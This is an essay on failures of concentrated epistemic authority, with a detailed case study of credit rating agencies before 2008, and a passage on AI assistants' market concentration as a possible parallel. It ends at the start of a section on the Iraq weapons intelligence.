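# Historical failures of concentrated epistemic authority as precedents for AI advice

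## What concentrated epistemic authority is and why it can fail

An epistemic authority is a source whose judgement people accept instead of weighing the evidence themselves. Family doctors are epistemic authorities for most patients, as weather services are for most sailors. This usually works, and modern life depends on it. But when nearly everyone relies on the same source for the same question, one mistake affects all of them at once, and few people have looked at the evidence and could object.

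Well-documented failures of concentrated epistemic authority include the credit ratings on mortgage securities before 2008, the intelligence on Iraq's weapons, Trofim Lysenko's biology in the Soviet Union, the population models behind China's one-child policy, and Horizon, the British Post Office's faulty accounting system. People now take a growing share of their questions to AI systems, nearly all of which come from a handful of companies. Whether the older failures are a guide to AI advice depends on what went wrong in them, and describing that requires a few distinctions.

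### Why people defer

Hardwig (1985), in *Epistemic Dependence*, argued that deferring to experts is often the only rational course, even though it can look like laziness. He believed that smoking causes lung cancer, and many other things, without possessing the evidence. He could imagine gathering the evidence for any one of these beliefs, but not for all of them. His grounds were indirect. In such cases, a layperson, B, has good reasons to believe that an expert, A, has good reasons to believe a proposition p. B may never have investigated p, may lack the talent to do so, and may not follow A's reasons on hearing them. Hardwig still considered B's belief rational, because the alternative is to call most beliefs in any complex culture irrational.

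When B believes p because of A's research, B's reasons are evidence about A and add nothing to the case for p itself. A chain of people citing one another has to end in someone who has investigated p, so a million people who believe p on A's word provide no more evidence for p than A does alone.

A layperson who checks an expert's credentials still depends on experts, because the only way to check is to ask other experts. Experts also rely on one another within their own fields. Hardwig's example was a particle-physics experiment whose published report had 99 authors. One of them told him that no single university or national laboratory could have run the experiment, and that many of the 99 would not have known how a given number in the report was arrived at.

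Hardwig accepted that a layperson may have grounds for refusing to defer, such as suspecting that the expert has an interest in the outcome, is lying, is covering for colleagues, or is giving in to pressure from the rest of the field. He thought such suspicions mattered less among experts, because peers can test the argument itself and will detect a colleague's bias. That holds only while peers can see the evidence and are free to speak. He also granted that a layperson can defer for good reasons and still believe something false, because even the best experts of the day may be wrong.

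*Epistemic Authority* (Zagzebski, 2012) gives a stronger account of deference, adapted from Joseph Raz's theory of political authority. On its "preemption" thesis, once I learn that an authority believes p, that fact becomes my reason for believing p and replaces my earlier reasons for or against it, rather than being weighed alongside them. The reason is also independent of content, so if the authority had believed q, I would have had the same reason to believe q. This deference is justified by my own conscientious judgement that following the authority will leave me with beliefs that better survive my reflection.

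Jäger (2015), in *Epistemic Authority, Preemptive Reasons, and Understanding*, objected that discarding all of one's earlier reasons gives problematic results. If a trusted doctor prescribes thousands of pills a day, the prescription itself gives the patient a reason to doubt the doctor, but a patient who had set aside all her own reasons would swallow the pills. Discarding one's own reasons also does social harm, which matters more for concentrated authority. People who replace their own reasons stop sharing them, so scattered observations that might have exposed an error are never combined.

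### Concentration, capture and honest failure

Accounts of experts who got things wrong tend to conflate three conditions that need separate names. *Public health and expert failure* (Koppl, 2021) contains an example of each.

- Concentration is the state in which most decisions on a question rest on one source, or on a few that do not judge independently. In a national emergency the British government takes its scientific advice mainly from one body, the Scientific Advisory Group for Emergencies (SAGE).
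- Capture is control of a source's judgements by someone with a stake in them, through money, appointment, threat or ownership. The prosecutor in a rape case at Duke University induced the private DNA laboratory he had hired to withhold evidence that favoured the accused.
- Honest failure is a wrong judgement that the source itself believed, with no one controlling it. Some epidemiologists assumed that everyone is equally likely to meet and infect everyone else, and so probably overestimated how many people must be immune before an epidemic dies down. (Other modellers defend the simple assumption, so the example is open to dispute.)

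Concentrating epistemic authority in one source determines how far an error spreads and how long it lasts, but it doesn't by itself make the source wrong. A sole source can be right for decades. Capture and honest failure explain why errors arise, and they need different remedies. Protecting a source's budget from interested parties may guard against capture, but it doesn't correct a mistake that everyone at the source sincerely believes.

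Capture and honesty are harder to separate in practice than in theory, because incentives can bias experts who believe they are being honest. Koppl describes an econometrician who searches hard for flaws in an analysis when the result is unwelcome and less hard when it is welcome. The published work then leans toward welcome results, even though no one ordered this and the econometrician would be mortified to hear it.

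### Koppl's theory of expert failure

The economist Roger Koppl had already built a general theory on observations of this kind. *Expert Failure* (Koppl, 2018) starts from the idea that experts are ordinary people. It defines an expert as anyone paid for an opinion, however much or little that person knows. A baseball umpire, for example, is paid to call balls fair or foul but may understand the game no better than the players do. Koppl then assumes that experts pursue their own ends like everybody else, that their thinking is limited and prone to error, and that incentives skew their errors, with or without their knowledge.

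In this theory, the likelihood of failure depends mainly on whether the expert has a monopoly or competitors, and on whether the expert decides for people or only advises them. The names and examples below are his.

| | Monopoly expert | Competing experts |
|---|---|---|
| The expert decides | "Rule of experts": state eugenics programmes, central economic planning. Highest chance of failure | "Quasi-rule of experts": school vouchers, representative democracy |
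| The non-expert decides, perhaps on advice | "Expert-dependent choice": state-enforced religion | "Self-rule or autonomy": *Consumer Reports*, venture capital. Lowest chance of failure |

A monopolist has no rival with a reason to point out its mistakes. An expert who decides for people also takes away their last safeguard, the ability to ignore bad advice. Many real arrangements fall between the two rows because of mandated reliance, where a law, rule or contract requires people to act on a source's judgement or presumes it correct. The source still only gives opinions, but the mandate gives them the effect of decisions.

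Koppl adds two further influences. Complexity raises the risk because experts have to work from simplified models, which tend to leave out indirect causes. Having a single buyer also raises it. Police and prosecutors are often the only significant customers for forensic science in the United States, so laboratories that nominally compete all have the same reason to please them. The Duke laboratory was a private firm that could presumably have refused the prosecutor without much harm to its business, but it went along with him. Competition among sellers is therefore a weak protection when the buyer wants a particular answer and there are no other customers.

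Koppl applies his argument mainly to SAGE. During the 2009 influenza pandemic, the group reviewed the work of three independent modelling teams and stressed to ministers how uncertain the results were. By May 2020 the government was describing SAGE's job as providing "unified scientific advice". Koppl links this narrowing to the neglect of the economic costs of lockdowns, a failure he considers well documented and attributes partly to the absence of economists from the core group. His reading of SAGE's history is plausible, but it does not test his argument, because he has no similar group with a different structure to compare it with and he concedes that examples of expert failure are often contested.

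Failure is hard to define in this context. *Cascading expert failure* (Murphy, 2022) defines it as advice that leads to a worse outcome than the user anticipated, and uses a network model to show how such a failure can spread to sectors that never bought the advice. By this definition, a careful forecast also fails if bad luck makes the outcome worse than the user expected. Anyone judging a historical case therefore has to consider both the outcome and what the source could have known at the time.

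Koppl wants rival experts, but Hardwig grants that when experts disagree, the layperson has no method for choosing between them and must suspend belief or settle the matter on some nonrational basis. Koppl answers that a client who hears several opinions gives each expert a reason to explain why the others are wrong, so experts come to behave "less like mysterious wizards and more like helpful teachers". This works to the extent that the client can follow the explanations. It may work quite well for a minister choosing between two epidemic models, and hardly at all for a patient comparing two readings of a scan. Even then, the patient at least learns from the disagreement that the question is open.

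### The arithmetic of agreement

Rival sources help only if they make different mistakes. Suppose three advisors answer a yes-or-no question, each is right 80% of the time, and their errors are independent. The chance that all three are right is 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8 = 0.512, and the chance that exactly two are right is 3 × 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.2 = 0.384, so the majority is right 89.6% of the time. If the three always err together, the majority is right only 80% of the time, the same as a single advisor.

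The effect on unanimous advice is larger. Three independent advisors are all wrong only 0.8% of the time, so when they agree, they are right about 98.5% of the time. Three advisors who always err together agree every time but are right only 80% of the time. Someone who sees only three matching answers can't tell which kind of advisors gave them. Correlated error is the tendency of several sources to be wrong on the same questions, which makes their agreement weaker evidence than it seems.

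Statisticians have a convenient way to express the loss. If n sources are equally reliable and the average correlation between the errors of any two is r, they are worth about as much as

n / (1 + (n − 1)r)

independent sources. The formula comes from the variance of an average. Averaging n independent estimates divides the variance of one estimate by n. If the errors are correlated, the variance shrinks only to (1 + (n − 1)r)/n of its original size, and the formula gives the number of independent estimates that would have achieved the same reduction. With r at 0 the sources count in full, and with r at 1 they count as one. Five advisors with r = 0.6 come to 5/3.4, or about 1.5. Adding more of the same hardly helps, as the total can never exceed 1/r, which here is about 1.7.

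The correlation r measures whether one advisor is more likely to be wrong on a question when another is wrong on it. This differs from how often they agree. Two excellent advisors nearly always agree because both are nearly always right, but their errors may still be unrelated. If advisors err 20% of the time and r is 0.6, a second advisor is wrong in 68% of the cases where the first is wrong, compared with 20% if their errors were independent.

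The formula applies strictly to averages of numerical estimates. The accuracy of a majority vote also depends on how errors cluster among three or more advisors, which pairwise correlations do not determine. In one simple model, five advisors give a common answer 60% of the time and judge separately otherwise. Their majority is right in 85.7% of cases, compared with 94.2% for five independent advisors. The cause of the correlation cannot be inferred from r, because shared data, copying, common training and a common paymaster can all raise it. Capture and honest failure may therefore produce the same correlation.

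### How many people ask AI, and how few companies answer

A large language model is a computer program, trained on a very large body of text, that writes by repeatedly predicting the next word or piece of a word. Further training, much of it on ratings of its answers, turns it into an assistant that responds to questions. An AI advisor is an AI system, now usually a large language model, whose answers people or institutions use to decide what to believe or do.

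The most popular AI assistant is ChatGPT, from the American company OpenAI. It had 100 million weekly users in November 2023, according to OpenAI figures collected in IT之家's *OpenAI 称 ChatGPT AI 周活用户超 12 亿，付费用户超过 1 亿* (2026). By December 2026 it had more than 1.2 billion, over 100 million of them paying, according to Mediasat's *ChatGPT tops 100 million paid users as OpenAI expands dots agents* (2026).

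Not all of this is advice, since people also use ChatGPT to write emails, fix code and make pictures, but the mix seems to be shifting. In Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Search Volume Is Now About 20% Of Google's*, an OpenAI product lead said that early use was mostly help with writing and coding, and that over the past year people had moved into looking up people, places and products and asking about health and finance. He said the volume of search-like queries was a fifth of Google's, but OpenAI did not disclose which Google figure it had used, so the ratio is only the company's claim. None of these totals separates a ministry's policy questions from a pupil's homework questions, so they don't show how much governments rely on AI advice.

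Estimates of AI assistants' market share differ a good deal depending on what analysts count. *ChatGPT покрыл 81,4% трафика ИИ-ассистентов* (2026) gives the marketing agency Graphite's figures for July to September 2026, which combine website visits and mobile app sessions. Infobae's *ChatGPT y Gemini dominan como los asistentes de IA más usados* (2026) gives the data firm Similarweb's figures for September 2026, which cover only browser visits.

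| Assistant (company) | Web and app sessions | Browser visits only |
|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT (OpenAI) | 81.4% | 56.4% |
| Gemini (Google) | 5% | 25.0% |
| Claude (Anthropic) | 6.8% | 9.6% |
| DeepSeek (DeepSeek) | 4% | 3.4% |
| Grok (xAI) | 1.9% | 2.3% |
| Copilot (Microsoft) | not counted | 1.5% |
| Perplexity (Perplexity) | 0.9% | 0.9% |

Search Engine Journal's *Report Puts AI At 76B Monthly Sessions, Drops Search Engine Comparison* notes that 89% of sessions worldwide are on mobile devices, so the wider count is probably more accurate for ChatGPT. It also notes that Graphite sells search-marketing services and Similarweb sells the data, so both have a commercial interest in the findings. ChatGPT's lead is shrinking on the browser measure, where it stood at 71.8% in October 2025. On either count, three companies receive more than 90% of the traffic.

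Neither count includes AI answers that reach people inside other products, such as Copilot in Windows and Office. Graphite estimates that Google now places AI-written summaries above the results of 62% of American searches, so many people receive an AI advisor's judgement without seeking it. Counting these answers would raise the shares of Google and Microsoft but would not add many names to the list.

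AI advisors have also begun to move towards the upper row of Koppl's table. In September 2026 OpenAI introduced "dots", agents that run all the time and act without a prompt. Mediasat reports that a dot can sign in to websites and pay for purchases with the user's permission, although the user still confirms every payment.

Market shares measure only how many suppliers there are. How close seven assistants come to being seven independent sources depends on r, the correlation between their errors, which researchers have begun to measure directly.

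## Credit rating agencies before 2008

A credit rating is an opinion about how likely a borrower is to repay a debt. Three companies, Moody's, Standard & Poor's (S&P) and Fitch, issue most of them. The safest debts are rated AAA, followed by AA, A and BBB. These count as investment grade, and traders call anything lower junk. Plus and minus signs divide the letter grades further, and each step on the full scale is called a notch.

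Before 2008 the agencies gave AAA ratings to trillions of dollars of securities that banks had made by pooling other debts, many of them American home loans. In 2007 and 2008 they downgraded thousands of those securities. Because a rating is a dated forecast, researchers could later check each one against what happened, which is possible for few other failures of expertise.

### How reliance became mandatory

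Ratings started as advice that investors were free to ignore. In 1975 the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates American securities markets, began using them in its rules on how much capital brokers must hold. It accepted only ratings from "nationally recognized statistical rating organizations", a status it gave to Moody's, S&P and Fitch. Other regulators adopted the designation, and ratings spread through financial law.

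Capital is money from a firm's owners that absorbs losses before lenders and depositors suffer any. It is expensive, so banks prefer assets that require little of it. Before the crisis, a BBB security required five times as much capital as a AAA one, according to *Credit Ratings and the Financial Crisis* (2010), a staff report for the Financial Crisis Inquiry Commission, which Congress had created.

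Other rules limited what investors could buy. *The Credit Rating Crisis* (Benmelech and Dlugosz, 2010) points out that pension funds faced restrictions tied to ratings and money market funds could hold only highly rated securities. An investor restricted to investment-grade securities couldn't buy a B-rated company loan, but could buy a AAA claim on a pool of B-rated loans. Such claims also paid more interest than corporate bonds with the same rating, so investors with rating limits had good reason to want them.

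Rules mandated reliance on credit ratings by restricting or penalizing purchases of lower-rated securities. A fund manager could still refuse to buy a AAA security they thought was dangerous, but often couldn't buy a BBB security they thought was safer than its rating. A bank could buy the BBB security but had to hold more capital against it.

But the law doesn't explain all of the deference. Money market funds could have bought AA securities, and Benmelech and Dlugosz find little difference between the default risks of AA and AAA bonds. Yet issuers produced a great deal of AAA and hardly any AA. They suggest that many investors used AAA as a mental shortcut for "no risk" and that issuers supplied what those investors wanted.

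### Who paid for the ratings

The agencies once earned their money from investors, who subscribed to their publications. In the early 1970s they began to charge bond issuers instead. A common explanation is that subscribers could pass ratings on to people who hadn't paid, while issuers increasingly needed ratings to sell their bonds. Under this issuer-pays arrangement, the public can see ratings for free, but a borrower chooses and pays the agency that judges it, so the agency depends on borrowers for business. Advertising and company-paid auditors raise the same problem for AI advice. Senator Carl Levin, a severe critic of the agencies who chaired the Senate subcommittee that investigated them, compared the arrangement to a party in court paying the judge's salary (*Opening Statement of Senator Carl Levin*, 2010).

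For some time the agencies stayed independent of their customers. Levin quoted a 1995 article about company treasurers who dreaded the agencies and could neither control nor escape them. Pooled debt changed the relationship, because investment banks regularly brought the agencies large deals and could take the next one to another agency. The three agencies' combined revenue rose from less than $3 billion in 2002 to more than $6 billion in 2007, and most of the increase came from rating complex securities.

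Eric Kolchinsky, a former manager at Moody's, told the Financial Crisis Inquiry Commission that he had managed to refuse only one deal while running a rating team. The banker went to another agency and still got the two AAA ratings he wanted. *Rating Shopping or Catering?* (Griffin, Nickerson and Tang, 2013) cites his account alongside that of a colleague, Gary Witt, who said underwriters were willing to threaten to drop an agency to win an argument.

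Like Koppl's forensic laboratories, the three agencies competed to please the same customers, the investment banks. The people relying on the ratings were mostly investors who paid the agencies nothing.

### How pooled mortgages became AAA bonds

Banks pooled thousands of mortgages and sold investors claims on the borrowers' monthly payments. Holders of the senior claim, or tranche, were paid first, and holders of the junior tranches took the first losses. In most deals, the agencies rated between 70% and 85% of the securities AAA, whatever loans were in the pool.

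The Commission's staff illustrated this with a pool of two bonds. Suppose each bond has a 50% chance of default, and a bank sells two claims on the pair. The junior claim fails if either bond defaults, and the senior claim fails only if both do. If the defaults are independent, the senior claim has a 25% chance of failing (0.5 × 0.5), so the bank has created a security that is safer than either bond. If the defaults are perfectly correlated, the bonds fail together or not at all, so the senior claim has a 50% chance of failing and is no safer than either bond.

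Pooling does not reduce the total expected loss. If defaults are independent, the junior claim fails 75% of the time and the senior claim 25%. If defaults are perfectly correlated, each claim fails 50% of the time. The structure only moves risk from one investor to another, and how much it moves depends on the correlation.

For two bonds that each default with probability p, the chance that both default is p² + r × p × (1 − p), where r is the correlation between their defaults. (The same quantity, applied to errors instead of defaults, determines how many independent advisors a group is worth.) The formula gives these chances of failure for the senior claim:

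| Correlation between defaults | Each bond has a 50% chance of default | Each bond has a 5% chance of default |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 25% | 0.25% |
| 0.2 | 30% | 1.2% |
| 1 | 50% | 5% |

Misjudging the correlation r can at most double the senior claim's risk of loss with the risky bonds, but can multiply it by 20 with the safer ones. For the safer bonds, even a correlation of 0.2 makes that risk almost five times as large. A rater can therefore judge every loan correctly and still be badly wrong about a AAA tranche.

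The banks then repeated the process. They pooled lower tranches, such as the BBB tranches from 100 mortgage pools, and cut them into new tranches to make a collateralized debt obligation, or CDO. The agencies rated most of it AAA as well. Banks also made CDOs from company loans and bonds. The second round depended even more than the first on the correlation staying low, because a BBB tranche is safe until losses in its pool pass a certain level, and then it loses money quickly. If house prices fall across the country, losses in all 100 pools may pass that level in the same year.

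The CDOs contained little that could have offset such a fall. Benmelech and Dlugosz examined 534 of them, issued between 2005 and 2007. On average, 70% of the contents were mortgage or home-equity securities, and 19% were tranches of other CDOs that themselves depended on housing. About three quarters consisted of mortgages that lenders had made in 2005 and 2006.

### What the agencies assumed

The Commission's staff reported that Moody's rated pools of mortgages by simulating 1,250 scenarios for the economy. House prices rose by about 4% a year on average across those scenarios. That average alone doesn't show that the model was flawed, because prices could still fall in some scenarios. But a senior tranche loses money only in the worst scenarios, so its rating depends on how many of the 1,250 included a deep fall in house prices across most of the country at once.

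The agencies also had little evidence about the loans themselves. Traditional 30-year fixed-rate mortgages had default rates of 1% to 2%. Lenders had since moved heavily into subprime loans, which go to people with weak credit records, and into loans with low early payments. Nobody had seen how these would perform in a bad housing market. Levin noted that many of the borrowers could keep paying only if they refinanced, and that they couldn't refinance once house prices stopped rising. The end of rising prices was therefore enough to push large numbers of them into default at the same time.

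The raters made an honest mistake in extending a short and favourable history too far, but competition also influenced the correlation assumption. An interview record of the Financial Crisis Inquiry Commission (2010) describes how Moody's heard that S&P was giving high ratings to poorly diversified CDOs. By early 2005, Moody's managers had concluded that they couldn't keep their own correlation model unchanged, because its results were out of line with S&P's. They kept the model but adjusted its correlation figures to bring its ratings closer to those of S&P and other rivals. Moody's published the new assumptions in June 2005 and was applying them by September.

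According to this one interviewee, Moody's had a separate opinion and gave it up because it was losing business over it. Two sources can come to share an error this way.

### The collapse

In July 2007, within days of each other, Moody's and S&P downgraded hundreds of subprime mortgage securities. Moody's began downgrading more than $10 billion of CDOs that October, and on 30 January 2008 S&P downgraded over 8,000 securities. By Benmelech and Dlugosz's count, Moody's downgraded 6,801 tranches of all kinds in 2007 and 29,545 in the first nine months of 2008, with a tranche counted twice if it was downgraded in both years. Nearly a third of these 36,346 had been AAA. In 2006 Moody's had downgraded only 885. The average downgrade was 5.6 notches in 2008, compared with 2.5 in 2006.

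According to Levin, by April 2010 the agencies had downgraded to junk 93% of the AAA subprime mortgage securities issued in 2006 and 91% of those issued in 2007.

None of these counts measures what investors finally lost, because a downgrade is a new forecast and a junk bond can still repay in full. But a downgrade was costly even to an investor whose bond kept paying, because capital rules and fund limits were tied to ratings. Prices also fell, and the banks and insurers in Benmelech and Dlugosz's tally wrote down $218 billion on CDOs of mortgages and similar assets, 42% of all their write-downs in the crisis.

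### Ratings above the model

*Did Subjectivity Play a Role in CDO Credit Ratings?* (Griffin and Tang, 2009) tests whether the rating agencies followed their own models. It covers 916 CDOs from 1997 to 2007 and uses the data that one of the three agencies had used to rate them. If the agencies had only been wrong about house prices, their ratings should still have matched their models.

"Did Subjectivity Play a Role in CDO Credit Ratings?" compares a rating agency's model with a simple simulation and finds that the model was an ordinary one. The share of each CDO rated AAA in the simulation had a correlation of 0.82 with the share rated AAA in the agency's model. The correlation between the model's AAA shares and those the agency actually assigned was only 0.49. In 84% of cases, analysts made the AAA tranche larger than the model allowed, and on average they added 12.1 percentage points.

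The agency raised the AAA share most for the weakest deals. In the fifth of CDOs where the model allowed the least AAA, it allowed 42.6%, and the agency added 26.8 percentage points to reach 69.4%. In the fifth where the model allowed the most, about 85%, the agency added almost nothing. This partly explains why CDOs with very different contents had AAA tranches of similar size.

An analyst may have good reason to adjust a model's result, for example because a CDO has a good manager or carries insurance that the model leaves out. Griffin and Tang checked for such reasons and found that they didn't explain the additions. If the analysts had been using real knowledge, CDOs with large additions should have done at least as well as the rest, but Griffin and Tang found that the agency later downgraded those CDOs more.

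The agency also departed from its published standards. Before April 2007, only 1.4% of the AAA tranches met its stated limit for AAA default risk, and most met only the limit for AA. Griffin and Tang estimate that if the agency had followed both its model and its standards, the AAA tranches would have been rated BBB on average, which would have required banks to hold five times as much capital against them.

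Within a single agency, the analysts who issue a rating deal with the bank that pays for it, while a separate surveillance team monitors the security afterwards and has much less contact with the bank. Griffin and Tang's *Did Credit Rating Agencies Make Unbiased Assumptions on CDOs?* compared the two teams' assumptions for 355 CDOs, all recorded within 180 days of each other for the same CDO. Both teams used the same model. The surveillance team's correlation figure was 14.9% higher on average, and it judged the pool's assets to be at least one notch worse in 36.8% of the CDOs and at least one notch better in only 9.9%.

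The differences remained when the pool was complete at the time of rating, when the two reports were issued close together, and when both dated from before 2007. They also predicted which AAA tranches the agency would later downgrade, so the surveillance team had been more accurate. By that team's figures, 19.7% of the CDOs had at least one AAA tranche that failed the agency's own test. The agency doesn't appear to have acted on this at the time.

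### Two agencies, one answer

The agencies' agreement could reasonably have reassured investors. Among CDO tranches that both Moody's and S&P rated and at least one rated AAA, 96.3% by value received AAA from both, according to Griffin and colleagues. Investors accepted lower interest on tranches with two AAA ratings than on tranches with one, so they evidently saw the second rating as extra assurance.

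There are two main theories of how issuers could exploit such trust. In rating shopping, a bank approaches several agencies and uses only the most favourable ratings. The agencies may be honest, but investors never see the unfavourable opinions. In rating catering, an agency relaxes its own standards to win the business. The theories differ in what they predict for a CDO with only one rating. If banks were shopping among honest agencies, a missing rating would be a bad sign, because the other agency may have refused to give AAA. CDOs with two ratings should therefore do better. If the agencies were catering, a second rating would not offer that reassurance.

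Griffin and colleagues examined 2,790 CDOs and found that AAA tranches with two ratings defaulted more often than those with one. To find out why, they collected the assumptions Moody's and S&P had each made about the same 716 CDOs. The two agencies' default probabilities differed by 30.3% on average and their default correlations by 57.2%. These differences would have changed the size of the AAA tranche by 10.5% if both sets of assumptions had been used in the same model.

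In practice, the two agencies' AAA tranches were usually identical. When Moody's assumptions supported a AAA tranche 10% larger than S&P's did, S&P's analysts raised theirs about 7% above their own model's output. In the opposite case, Moody's raised its tranche by about 3.5%. The agencies didn't discuss deals with each other, but a banker could tell one what the other was prepared to offer. After the market turned, the agency that had originally thought a pool riskier downgraded the CDO further than the other did.

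Griffin and colleagues note that their regressions only approximate how the agencies dealt with each other, and that S&P may sometimes have adjusted its ratings towards Moody's because of information outside the models. The adjusted ratings later performed poorly, which counts against that explanation.

The agencies began with different answers, but commercial pressure removed the difference before investors could see it. Their agreement was therefore much weaker evidence than investors thought. Publishing the disagreement would have shown investors that nobody knew the default correlation, which was the most useful information the agencies could have given them.

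Benmelech and Dlugosz appear to contradict this, but they studied different securities. They found that tranches with one rating were *more* likely to be downgraded, which fits shopping. Their regressions cover 30,499 tranches that banks had packaged into CDOs, mostly mortgage securities, whereas Griffin and colleagues studied the CDOs themselves. Their ratings data also end in January 2008, before many of the downgrades. Both results could be right if shopping was more common for the securities that went into CDOs and catering was more common for the finished CDOs. Benmelech and Dlugosz doubt that shopping caused the collapse, since more than 80% of their tranches had two or three ratings.

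Evidence from corporate bonds is mixed on whether competition improves ratings. According to Griffin and colleagues, Becker and Milbourn (2011) found that as Fitch gained market share, the quality of Moody's and S&P's corporate ratings fell and their ratings became more generous. But Griffin and colleagues also cite Xia (2012), who found that S&P's corporate ratings improved when it faced competition from Egan-Jones, a small agency paid by investors. The two findings are consistent if the effect of competition depends on who pays the rival. Competing for issuers' fees gives an established agency a reason to be lenient, and a rival paid by investors can expose that leniency.

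### Conflict of interest or shared error?

After the downgrades, a managing director at Moody's wrote that the firm's errors made it look incompetent, or as if it had sold its soul for revenue, or a little of both. S&P's president, Deven Sharma, gave Congress a more favorable explanation of his firm's record in October 2008. He said that virtually nobody had anticipated what was happening, and that SEC examiners had found no evidence that S&P had compromised its standards to please issuers.

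There is something to this defence. Several of the banks that put these securities together also lost heavily on them. Citigroup wrote down $34.1 billion on CDOs of mortgages and similar assets, and Merrill Lynch $26.1 billion, which is odd behaviour for firms that knew the ratings were false. (It is less odd for the individuals who worked there. One witness told Levin's subcommittee that when he questioned a deal, a banker answered "IBG-YBG", meaning that both of them would be gone by the time it failed.)

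The surveillance team's figures also suggest that a more detached rater would not have avoided the disaster. If the rating analysts had used that team's estimates of portfolio risk, the average AAA tranche would have shrunk from 67.5% of the CDO to 66%. The surveillance team had less reason to please the customer and was more accurate, but it had the same model and was still far too optimistic.

The additions beyond the model had a larger effect. Removing them and enforcing the published standards would have lowered the average AAA tranche to BBB. But BBB is still investment grade, and according to Levin's figures, more than 90% of subprime AAA securities from the worst years ended up rated junk. The comparison is rough because the two samples contain different securities, but it suggests that conflict of interest accounts for a good part of the ratings inflation, and that most of the rest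 came from a view of housing that nearly everyone in the business shared.

S&P had a revised CDO model in the summer of 2005 but held it back for more than a year. Levin says internal emails show that it did so because the new model would have forced it to downgrade CDOs it had already rated. In July 2006 S&P changed its mortgage model so that new BBB subprime securities needed 40% more protection against losses, but it didn't retest the old ones. Moody's also strengthened its mortgage model and applied it only to new securities. The mistake had been honest at first, but by then the agencies knew that their earlier assumptions were too weak and had a financial reason not to correct them.

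The same three agencies also dominated the market for corporate bond ratings, where issuers paid them and regulators relied on their ratings in the same rules. Becker and Milbourn found that competition for issuers' fees made corporate ratings somewhat too generous, but those ratings suffered no comparable collapse. Concentration, mandated reliance and payment by issuers therefore can't be enough, even together, to produce a failure on this scale.

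Several things set corporate bonds apart. The agencies had decades of corporate defaults to learn from, with Moody's records going back to 1970. Investors could compare a rating with the company's accounts and share price. A company can't easily restructure itself to suit a rating formula, whereas the bankers who designed CDOs had free access to the agencies' software and could see the likely result before asking for a rating. Unlike a single company's rating, a tranche's AAA rating depends on the correlation between many loans. These differences all occurred together, so the comparison can't show which mattered most.

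The comparison between the two teams inside one agency is better controlled, because they used the same model on the same securities. It shows that the incentive had a modest effect. I would read it differently if the surveillance team had rejected most of the AAA tranches.

### What changed after 2008

According to the Congressional Research Service's *Credit Rating Agencies and Their Regulation* (2010), by April 2010 the SEC had required agencies to publish statistics on how their ratings changed, given rival agencies access to the data behind pooled securities so that they could offer unsolicited ratings, and removed some references to ratings from its own rules. The Dodd-Frank Act, which became law that July, went further. It required federal regulators to remove ratings from their rules, called for the disclosure of ratings that issuers had sought, and introduced yearly SEC examinations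 of every recognised agency.

The SEC (2025) reports that the law still prohibits it from regulating the substance of ratings or the methods behind them, and that its staff don't assess the quality of either. Levin had expected the reform to end a ban on the SEC evaluating rating models. The SEC's examiners check whether agencies follow their own procedures. In 2024 they found that a large agency and a medium-sized one had each failed to record why a rating on a pooled security differed from the model's result. Such records would make it possible to trace unexplained additions like those Griffin and Tang found.

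The market remains concentrated. *S&P, Moody's and Fitch Dominate Ratings Market* (Inside Mortgage Finance, 2012) reported that the three agencies accounted for 96% of all ratings in 2012 by the SEC's count. More recent SEC figures give S&P 50% and Moody's 31.7% of 2.11 million ratings, as quoted in a press release by Egan-Jones, which competes with both and has an interest in showing that they dominate. Newer firms have done better in particular markets. Kroll, for example, led the rating of mortgage securities in 2025, according to *Kroll Stays Ahead in MBS, Fitch Gains Ground in ABS* (Bancroft, 2026).

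Some of the remaining concentration comes from private rules. The GAO, which audits federal programmes for Congress, noted that contracts and investment guidelines often name particular agencies, and that this keeps new agencies out. Dodd-Frank's instruction to federal regulators doesn't apply to such contracts or to the US states, which regulate insurance.

State regulators still let insurers use ratings to work out how much capital they need. This matters most in private credit, the loans that investment funds and other non-bank lenders make directly to companies. Agencies often rate this debt privately, showing the rating only to the issuer and selected investors. Small and medium-sized agencies issue more than 80% of the private ratings on insurers' investments. The National Association of Insurance Commissioners (NAIC), through which the state regulators coordinate, accepts ratings from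 any agency registered with the SEC. It has conceded that this may amount to "blind reliance", since the SEC doesn't judge the ratings either.

More recent private ratings may also be inflated, according to *Financial Times* articles reproduced in a response to the European securities regulator, ESMA (2026). The number of privately rated securities rose from 2,850 in 2019 to 8,152 in 2023, and a study by the National Association of Insurance Commissioners (NAIC) put private ratings two to three notches above the NAIC's own scores. The study is contested, and the gap doesn't show which ratings are wrong. In October 2025 the Bank for International Settlements, which serves central banks, also warned that ratings of private loans might be "systemically" inflated.

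KBRA, as Kroll's agency now calls itself, defends its private ratings by saying that it uses the same methods and staff for them as for public ones. It also says the private ratings have been slightly more stable, at 97.7% against 96% on its own measure. But stability is weak evidence of accuracy, because Moody's downgraded only 1.2% of its pooled securities in 2006, the year before the collapse.

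Egan-Jones, whose investor-paid ratings once seemed to keep S&P honest, is now in a dispute with the SEC over a rule that forbids an agency to rate a client that provides 10% or more of its yearly revenue. In late 2025 an insurance company asked Egan-Jones for so many ratings that the insurer's fees would exceed the limit, and in March 2026 the SEC refused an exemption, as Bloomberg Law's *Egan-Jones Criticizes SEC Over Client Concentration Limits* (2026) reported. The refusal does not show that the ratings were wrong. But an insurer needs less capital against an investment with a higher rating, so it has a reason to want generous ratings even on debt that it owns. Having investors pay for ratings is therefore a weaker safeguard when the rules also reward those investors for high ratings.

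## Intelligence assessments of Iraq's weapons, 2002-2003

In October 2002, US intelligence agencies reported that Iraq had chemical and biological weapons and was rebuilding its nuclear weapons programme. The United States and its allies invaded in March 2003 and found neither stockpiles nor active programmes. Unlike the credit raters, the agencies had no fee-paying customers to please, and some of their own experts had objected in writing. They still gave the president and Congress a confident joint assessment that was wrong on nearly every important point.

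The fullest American account of how this happened is the 2005 *Report to the President of the United States* by the Commission on the Intelligence Capabilities of the United States Regarding Weapons of Mass Destruction. President George W. Bush appointed the commission, usually known as Robb-Silberman after its two chairmen, and gave it access to the agencies' files.

### The October 2002 Estimate

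A National Intelligence Estimate is the agencies' most authoritative written judgement on a question of national security. The National Intelligence Council coordinates the work, which usually takes several months. The agencies negotiate the text, and any of them can add a dissent. All have an equal say, even when one knows far more about the subject than the rest.

A senator asked for the Estimate on Iraq on 9 September 2002, and it took about three weeks because Congress wanted it quickly. After the invasion, the Iraq Survey Group, the American-led team that searched for the weapons, could check most of the Estimate's claims.

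| | The Estimate, October 2002 | The Iraq Survey Group |
|---|---|---|
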